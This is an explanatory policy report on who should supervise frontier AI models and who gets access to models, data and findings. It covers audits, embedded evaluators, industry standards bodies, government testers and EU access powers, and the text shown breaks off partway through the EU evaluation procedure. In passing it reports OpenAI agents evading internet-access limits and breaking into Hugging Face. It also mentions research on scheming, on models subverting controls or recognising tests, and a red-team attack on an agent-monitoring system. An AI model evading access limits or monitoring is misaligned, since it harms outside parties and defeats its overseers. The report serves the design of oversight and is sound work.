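# Who should supervise AI systems, and who should have access to the models, data and findings

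## What supervising an AI system involves and who does it now

Supervising an AI system means checking what it can do, how it behaves, and whether the company behind it keeps its safety promises. Supervision mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The company that trains a model is its developer, and an organization that uses the model in its own work or service, such as a hospital, bank or software firm, is a deployer. A model is a very large set of learned numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

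Supervising AI systems involves two questions that people easily merge. The first is who checks the system, which could be the developer, a government body or a private evaluator. The second is who may see the model, the data about its behaviour and the results of the checking. Settling one does not settle the other. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR saw a good deal of private evidence and published its conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public could not see most of the grounds for those conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, faced losing access to the models themselves.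 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that AISI would not get the two companies' new models to test.

### One model from training to use

A model passes through roughly four stages, and the evidence changes at each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of evidence that an outside auditor might want, from the weights to board minutes and casual conversations with staff. The table sorts the main kinds by stage.

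| Stage | What someone can check | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Which abilities are emerging; whether training rewards bad behaviour | Weights and saved checkpoints, training data, computing records, design documents | The developer |
| Internal use | Whether staff monitor and contain the AI agents they run | Transcripts, monitoring alerts, permission settings, incident reports, minutes | The developer |
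| Release | Dangerous abilities, bad tendencies, strength of safeguards | Test results, test questions and scoring rules, outside evaluators' reports | The developer; evaluators hold their own results, usually under contract |
| Use by a deployer | Whether the whole product is safe in its setting; whether updates have changed it | Usage logs, filters and settings, user complaints, incident records | Developer and deployer, each with a part |

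During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. An evaluator who can test several of them can watch a behaviour appear. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that nobody intended), agreed in November 2026 to try this at OpenAI. Under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study, among other things, whether training gives a model an incentive to subvert the controls on itself or its successors.

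A developer's own staff often use a model long before the public hears of it. Much of this internal work goes to agents, which are models that act through software tools for long stretches with little human input. At this stage the company's practices matter as much as the model. Someone has to check whether the monitoring covers everything the agents do, whether a person reads the alerts, and what an agent could access if it misbehaved. The evidence for these checks is largely transcripts, which record the inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs of each run.

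Outsiders paid little attention to this stage until 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. That is hard to dispute, but it does not show that evaluators inside the company would have caught it, and Apollo Research was preparing to become such an evaluator at the time. Better evidence comes from a trial described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several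 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Testing before release is the most familiar kind of supervision. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, gives four examples of what evaluators test: whether the model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by helping with a biological weapon; whether it tends to deceive or sabotage; whether its safeguards withstand a determined attack; and how much it would help a real person carry out a harmful task. For some of these tests, the evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal hides what the model could have done.

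After release, the model becomes one part of a larger system, with an interface, data feeds and filters around it. Many systems with quite different risks can share one model, so a good test result for the model before release is weak evidence about any one of them, such as a hospital's triage tool. The model also keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues complain that some developers update a model during an evaluation, or swap in a weaker version without notice when demand is high. Either change can mean that earlier test results no longer describe the model in use.

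### Evaluations, audits and levels of access

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Giving a model a set of hard virology questions and scoring the answers is an evaluation. An audit checks a system or a company against stated claims or standards, and it uses evidence beyond test results. If a developer has promised to monitor all its internal agents, an auditor might read the logs, interview the engineers and look for agents that the monitoring misses. A model can do well on every evaluation while its developer fails the audit. (Usage varies: Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models.)

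Either kind of check depends on how much the checker can see, and the field has borrowed three terms from software testing for this.

- With black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs, for example by asking for help with a cyberattack and reading the reply.
- With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or its raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering.
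- With white-box access, the tester sees everything inside the model, including the weights, and could record the network's internal activity during an answer to look for signs that the model recognises a test.

Authors classify access differently. Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the tester's own examples, as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, source code, logs and company documents. This class is useful because much of what an auditor needs to know about internal use is in the company's records, not in the model. For example, a tester can't learn from the weights whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

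### Why developers check themselves first, and why that falls short

Checking starts with the developer because its staff know the system, have the computing power, and can test at any stage without asking permission. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, with weights that anyone could download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. Few organisations outside the large AI companies can run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it, asked outsiders to review the method, and changed the procedure after their comments, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

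The same company holds the evidence, chooses the tests and gains from release, and Brundage and colleagues argue that this can go wrong in two ways. A close-knit team can stop noticing certain dangers without meaning to, and a safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early because its firm is racing its rivals. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, since regulators relied too heavily on the manufacturer's certification of its own aircraft. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, and gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for inviting outsiders in. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* argues more broadly that decisions about training and deploying these models affect so many people that developers should not make them alone.

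There is some evidence that outside reviewers catch problems. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR assessed the next such report more favorably. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Both reviews found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning about itself, though neither uncovered a hidden catastrophe.

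This evidence has limits. Anthropic invited those reviews, and a developer with more to hide might not. Many of the people who argue for outside checking also do it for a living: staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another evaluator, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. According to that paper, outside evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks, and they have a fraction of the developer's computing budget and staff. Self-assessment alone is still not enough, but these limits suggest that outside checks should add to the developer's own testing, which is how both Brundage's group and Hurel's treat them.

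Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons for not simply publishing everything: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore read it on the public's behalf, and how useful this is depends on how freely they can report. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, outside testers had to get the company's written approval before publishing.

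### A short history of outside testing

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release, at the companies' invitation. Governments soon began testing models too, and Hurel and colleagues count 30 that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators still had only the access of ordinary users, and that early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. Access expanded quickly in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The three-week trial at Anthropic followed in March. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment, meaning that evaluators worked inside the developer with access like that of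 its staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work on those terms, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators.

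### Who does the checking in late 2026

Developers still do most of the testing. A small group of private evaluators also tests models. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, Irregular in cybersecurity and SecureBio in biological risks. METR, which has the widest reach, lists past work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The government evaluators are AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

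"Embedded" covers quite different arrangements. Anthropic describes METR's access as employee-like. It has also brought in the consultancy Accenture, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in this kind of work over five years. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four partners. At least some of their projects are narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but agreed that the programme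 was much more restrictive than promised. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them.

### The decisions, in order

Charnock and colleagues set out seven design questions for embedded assessments: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. Supervision as a whole raises more questions, and the answers to the early ones constrain the answers to the later ones.

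1. Decide which models, which risks and which stages need watching. Rules that apply only at release leave out internal use.
2. Choose the body in charge, whether public, private or some division of labour between the two.
3. Settle what that body can compel. A tester that relies on consent loses its access when a developer says no.
4. Pick the evaluators, and work out who pays them and what ties to the developer would disqualify them.
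5. Set how much of the model and the company they may see, at what point and for how long.
6. Protect what they see, including trade secrets, weights and users' personal data.
7. Decide which other outsiders get in. Academic researchers want models and usage data, and customers may want a model under restricted release, which only approved users can have.
8. Decide who reads the findings, what the developer may redact beforehand, and who has to respond.
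9. Agree before anything goes wrong how an inquiry will work. The investigators at OpenAI last summer could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

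## Choosing the body in charge

By the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers agreed that somebody outside their companies should test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised their proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body with industry funding and federal oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

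Other candidates are already at work, including staff at the companies that use AI, private evaluators such as METR, and government testers. The supervisor needs staff who understand the systems and lose nothing by reporting bad news. It needs legal power, or a developer can shut it out. It must protect what it learns from thieves and rivals. It also has to work fast, since the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. And the public needs some way to hold the supervisor to account, because the public bears much of the risk. These requirements conflict, because people who know a company well often have friends there, and a body that keeps secrets well gives the public little to judge it by.

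### The deployer's human overseer

The person best placed to notice a particular mistake usually works for the deployer. The EU's AI Act relies on this for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily), override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately.

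The evidence is mixed on whether people who review an AI system's output catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated about 82% of cases correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from about 80% to 20%. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

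Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Green also worries that a nominal overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable. This objection seems right when the overseer has no time and no other information, but it is weaker when the overseer has both.

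Even a good overseer sees only one system in one setting. A loan officer can reject a strange credit decision but cannot find out whether the underlying model helps with cyberattacks or behaves differently when it recognises a test. The supervisor for those risks has to work closer to the developer.

### The developer's internal audit function

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work, and it reports directly to the board so that the managers it checks can't hide the results. Listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) worked out what such a department could do at a frontier developer. They found little evidence that outside checks on frontier developers went beyond narrow technical questions to company-wide risk management.

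One proposal divides auditing into three layers. Auditors of the model would check whether the safety tests reflect its real behaviour and whether its filters withstand attacks. Auditors of the surrounding systems would examine who has access to unreleased models, what the logs record, how the company protects its weights and how it responds to incidents. Auditors of governance would check who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board.

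Gomez and colleagues rate checks on the model as the most direct evidence of danger, but also the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways round safeguards. They rate governance checks as the slowest to go out of date and the least dependent on AI expertise. These ratings are their own judgements, drawn from auditing standards and published research rather than from audits of a frontier developer. They prefer a mixed team, in which an in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides what each of them may see.

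Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk controls are adequate, and to make sure the board gets the results. It leaves open whether that someone is an employee or an outside firm.

Internal auditors have a large advantage over visitors because they are there all year. They could find a gap in the monitoring of internal agents and check a month later whether anyone had closed it. They also add little security risk, since nothing has to leave the building. But the board they report to has a duty to the company, and Gomez and colleagues relay a warning that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving firm run by its founder. The public normally sees none of the findings. Internal audit therefore makes more sense as a source of evidence for an outside supervisor than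 as a replacement for one.

### Hassabis's proposal for an industry standards body

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, is the best-known proposal for an outside supervisor. It suggests a body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. The AI body would also get most of its money from industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives.

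1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any organisation whose model reaches the threshold counts as a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it publishes its weights. Everyone below the line is exempt.
2. The lab voluntarily shares each new frontier model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Labs to test the model in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. Testers also look for deception and for attempts to get round safeguards. The labs help to design the tests at first. Later the body writes its own and keeps them back, so that nobody can tune a model to pass.
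4. Once the procedure has proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass it before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
5. The labs work with the body to fix critical weaknesses that appear after release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among them.

Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, as did people who usually dislike regulation. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, thought it better than direct government control.

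Kahn describes the review period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which sets a maximum and no minimum. Both versions measure the period from release, so they leave out internal testing, such as the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

#### Funding, access and secrecy

Critics focused first on funding. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to guard against this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because the public members can acquire conflicts of their own.

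FINRA's record gives the critics some support. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who has said that the fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. FINRA can also label a high-risk brokerage "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which isn't a neutral party because it advises law firms in securities cases, found that FINRA had labelled no firms in the first year, while SLCG's own analysis of public records identified at least 13 candidates.

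The second worry is access, which developers now grant evaluators at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A standards body working under those terms could examine only what the labs chose to show it. Nguyen and colleagues would have each lab sign a multi-year agreement covering both its funding for the body and access to its models, including internal ones, so that the lab could not quietly withdraw either. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs AI safety research at the nonprofit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. The proposal contains no such roadmap, only the expectation that formal rules "could quickly follow".

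The comparison with stockbrokers fails on secrecy. A body that tests every frontier model before release would constantly produce findings that foreign intelligence services badly want, which a FINRA examination of a brokerage doesn't do. That would make the body one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), and two co-authors want rules for classified findings in place before testing produces any.

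People outside the big companies also object that certification would be harder for startups. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams it requires, and startups do not. Hassabis's exemption for models below the threshold answers much of this objection, but it doesn't help a small company that trains a very capable model.

#### From the proposal to the labs' own authority

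OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight, an important change from the July proposal, and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards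 body* (Gold, 2026).

The authority would set standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored it. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese-language account of the same report, adds that the working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that the US government's testing centre had the resources for the job. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be part of the first round.

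This leaves little of the FINRA model except the funding. US law makes nearly every broker that deals with the public join FINRA, and the SEC can overrule its decisions. Membership in the labs' authority would be voluntary, and nobody could overrule it. Leaving out open models also matters more than it once did, because the AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released only four to seven months earlier.

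Musk has suggested a simpler form of industry supervision, in which rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also get an early look at a competitor's product. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, doubts that Chinese labs would cooperate.

### How the government testers have fared

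Britain's AISI is the strongest evidence that a civilian government body can do this work. It had tested 16 models by the end of its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, and about twice as many by the end of 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting first-rate technical staff for less than the private sector pays. The number of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were, but AISI's record at least refutes the claim that no government can hire good enough people. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies.

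AISI's weakness is that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. MLex's headline after the first year described the institute as working "ahead of statutory powers", and two years later it still had none. Companies can therefore refuse, and reports in September said that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold their new models. Kelly noted that this was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. AISI can still test a model after release, as any customer can, but that is too late to influence the release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. AISI needs the companies' goodwill, so it has an obvious reason not to press for power over them.

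AISI is not independent of ministers either, since it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that Leung would be both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her double role helps AISI's findings reach people who can act on them, but it also makes AISI less independent in judging whether the government itself has handled AI well.

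The American centre has had a much harder year. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April it lost its new director, Colin Burns, within days because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has run it since. The Burns case points to a difficulty in hiring, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that makes them.

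In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership".

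Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it could use on a budget of $10 million a year. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone altered a result. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Outsiders can't tell an honest tester from a compliant one if they can't read its findings. The failure to publish is therefore a bigger problem than whom the centre reports to, since a tester close to ministers can still earn trust if people can check its work.

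### The case for and against the intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the administration was considering a more drastic option, in which the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence would oversee the review of new models (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The idea has persisted, and in October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

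The best argument for the agencies is that they can keep secrets. They have cleared staff, secure buildings and long practice in guarding what other states want to steal. They also know what hostile governments and terrorists are trying to do, so they can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a power grid would help an attacker. The NSA already has some capacity to evaluate models. If nobody in government examines a model's dangerous abilities, the United States might first learn of them from an adversary, a risk that Nguyen and colleagues take seriously.

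However, intelligence agencies look for threats to national security, and people have many other concerns about AI. Hatheway's examples are data privacy and the integrity of information. Hatheway also objects that the May plan would not necessarily let reviewers block a release, which would limit the review's usefulness however skilled the reviewers are. An agency that carries out its own cyber operations also has a conflict of interest, because it might prefer to use a model's hacking capabilities rather than have the developer remove them.

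There is also a practical objection to giving intelligence agencies a large role, which is that evaluators learn a lot from casual conversation and engineers may not talk freely to intelligence officers. The AI policy writer Leicht says that if NSA staff joined a lab's internal chat channel, "the channel would go quiet". Leicht also argues that such a role would move power away from democratic oversight, because almost nobody outside the agencies could see how they used it.

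The arguments for the agencies mostly concern what they know and how they store it, and neither requires them to be in charge. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community should tell test designers about threats without writing the tests. The results would be released in three tiers: unclassified ratings for everyone, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details for people with clearance. Nguyen and colleagues want the tiers fixed from the first day, because classification tends to spread where nobody has defined its limits. This arrangement keeps most of the benefit, but it depends on the agencies accepting a supporting role.

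### An international body

Frontier models cross borders, but a national supervisor answers to only one country. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Altman's proposed forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage over those that did not comply.

The main attraction of international involvement is legitimacy. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies on an American body from the start because, they argue, governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Hassabis hopes that an American body would lead to shared international standards. Kahn compares this to medicines, where many regulators abroad rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration.

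Control over markets cannot constrain a government that builds a model for its own military, because that government isn't selling anything. Supervising such a model would require an agreement between states with some form of inspection, and the states with the most advanced models would have to give foreign inspectors access to them. An international body is therefore the only candidate with a broad enough remit, but it is also the least able to act soon.

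### Private evaluators and the overall comparison

Private evaluators already do much of the hard work. Leicht argues for giving them more of it, partly because the US government lacks the staff and partly because nobody knows which department will be in charge of AI. Expertise in the Commerce Department would be wasted if the Treasury were put in charge, whereas an outside organisation could work for whichever department is chosen. Evaluators also know the labs' people and habits. Leicht considers it too intrusive for government officials to have permanent access to a company's offices and chat channels, so a private body would act as a buffer.

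Leicht concedes that the same familiarity can make evaluators too gentle. There are also few of them. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being a complete embedded evaluator and investigator, Apollo Research is getting there, and most others have a much narrower scope. Hatheway, who says METR takes computing credits from labs it works with, would prefer a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits with their own computing power and money.

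The table compares the seven candidates. The entries are judgements, and those for bodies that do not yet exist are partly guesswork.

| Body | Expertise | Independence | Legal power | Ability to hold secrets | Speed | Answerability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's human overseer | Knows the setting, not the model | Low: works for the deployer | Can stop the deployer's own use | Needs few secrets | Immediate, case by case | Indirect, through the deployer's legal duties |
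| Developer's internal audit | High if outside specialists help | Low to medium: reports to the board | None beyond the company | High: nothing leaves the building | High: present all year | Almost none |
| Industry standards body | Potentially high | Low to medium: industry pays | None in the labs' current plan | Untested, and a prime target for spies | Quick to set up | Weak without federal oversight |
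| Private third-party auditors | High, but very few people | Medium: most still need an invitation | None of their own | Medium: rests on contracts | High | Weak unless they can publish freely |
| Civilian government agency | Strong at AISI, stretched at CAISSI | Good towards industry, weaker towards ministers | None at AISI or CAISSI; the EU's AI Office has some | Good with cleared staff | Medium | Potentially the best, if it publishes |
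| Security agencies | Strong on cyber and weapons, narrow elsewhere | Free of industry money, close to the executive | Depends on the White House | Highest | Medium | Weak: most of the work is secret |
| International body | Would have to borrow it | Depends on its members | None until states grant it | Weak: many governments involved | Slowest | Remote, through member governments |

No option is strong on every criterion. A civilian agency comes closest because a legislature can fix its worst faults by giving it legal powers, a larger budget and a duty to publish. Legislation can't remove an industry body's interest in its members or an intelligence agency's need for secrecy. But fixing an agency takes time, and in the meantime private evaluators have the skilled staff.

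### Public duty, private evaluators

Most serious proposals therefore divide supervision between the government and private evaluators. The government decides what a developer must allow and what happens after a bad result, and the evaluators do the testing and inspection. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House that OpenAI supports, would, for example, require frontier developers to host outside evaluators.

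Under Leicht's version, the administration would announce, without waiting for a law, that it wants evaluators inside the labs to investigate incidents and permanently monitor safety practices. Leicht expects the companies to comply, since OpenAI and Anthropic won't want to sue the government while they prepare to go public. If something looked wrong, a White House official would call a chief executive and ask for the evaluators to investigate. Evaluators who saw a catastrophe coming could call someone in government with the power to intervene. Leicht calls this arrangement objectionable and would prefer legislation, but does not expect any in time.

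Nguyen and colleagues focus more on who funds each part of the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would fund shared testing tools, which every evaluator could use so that results are comparable. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations, for instance a partnership between RAND, which has done classified research for decades, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights. Nguyen and colleagues admit that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

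Both designs leave the government with work that it can't contract out. Evaluators in Leicht's scheme have hardly any authority, and an official must still decide on each intervention. Someone also has to check the evaluators, and Leicht admits that this takes some expertise inside government. A state that closed its own testing centre and relied wholly on contractors couldn't tell when they were wrong. This is a good reason to keep bodies like CAISSI and AISI even if private firms do most of the testing.

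Dividing the work also makes it easy for everyone to assume that somebody else is responsible. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluations risk "ending up as a checkbox exercise" without a clear allocation of responsibilities and a requirement to fix what evaluators find. If an embedded evaluator discovered that a developer's monitoring misses a whole class of internal agents, a workable allocation would look like this.

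- The developer answers for the gap and for closing it. Hosting an evaluator does not transfer that duty, and neither does a favourable report.
- The evaluator answers for the quality of the check and for telling the right official promptly, even if the developer objects.
- The official answers for the decision that follows, including a decision to do nothing.
- The body that approved the evaluator answers for that choice if the evaluator turns out to have been careless or compromised.
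- A deployer answers for how it uses the finished product, but not for a flaw upstream that it had no way of seeing.

When an evaluator phones a government official with a concern, no rule obliges the official to act. If the official does nothing, the public will probably never learn about the call.

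## Giving the supervisor legal powers

An evaluator can warn officials only about what it has seen, and in late 2026 outsiders get access to frontier developers almost entirely by invitation. The developer decides which model they may test, with what tools and for how long, and it can refuse the next request without giving a reason. A legal right of entry gives those decisions to the supervisor and exposes the developer to penalties if it refuses. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such right, so it can do little when a company refuses.

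Many laws impose duties on developers without giving the supervisor a right of entry. Some make a developer send reports to a government office but don't let the office check them against the company's records. Others make the developer hire an outside auditor but usually let the company choose which one. American state laws take these two forms. Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's AI Act lets a public authority demand the model itself.

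Voluntary access has advantages. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic goes further than any American law now in force requires, and it took months to arrange rather than years. Staff who want an evaluator there will also explain how things work, whereas a company under compulsion may answer through its lawyers. But developers have less reason to invite an evaluator when they have more to hide, so a legal power should be judged by what it would make a reluctant company do.

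### The EU's power to demand a model

The AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 92 lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate such a model to check whether the company is complying, if the documents the Office has requested don't settle the matter. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU, which the Act presumes possible for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts.

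The Act describes the access loosely, as an API (the software connection that ordinary customers use) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have argued that this didn't cover the weights. In March 2026 the Commission drafted rules that named the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer's own employees have. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Uuk (2026) welcomed this in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* because it made long court disputes over access less likely.

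The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), kept all of these. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An evaluation under the regulation would run as follows.

1. The Commission adopts a decision that names the access it wants and sets a deadline. It can specify minimum speed and capacity, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use.
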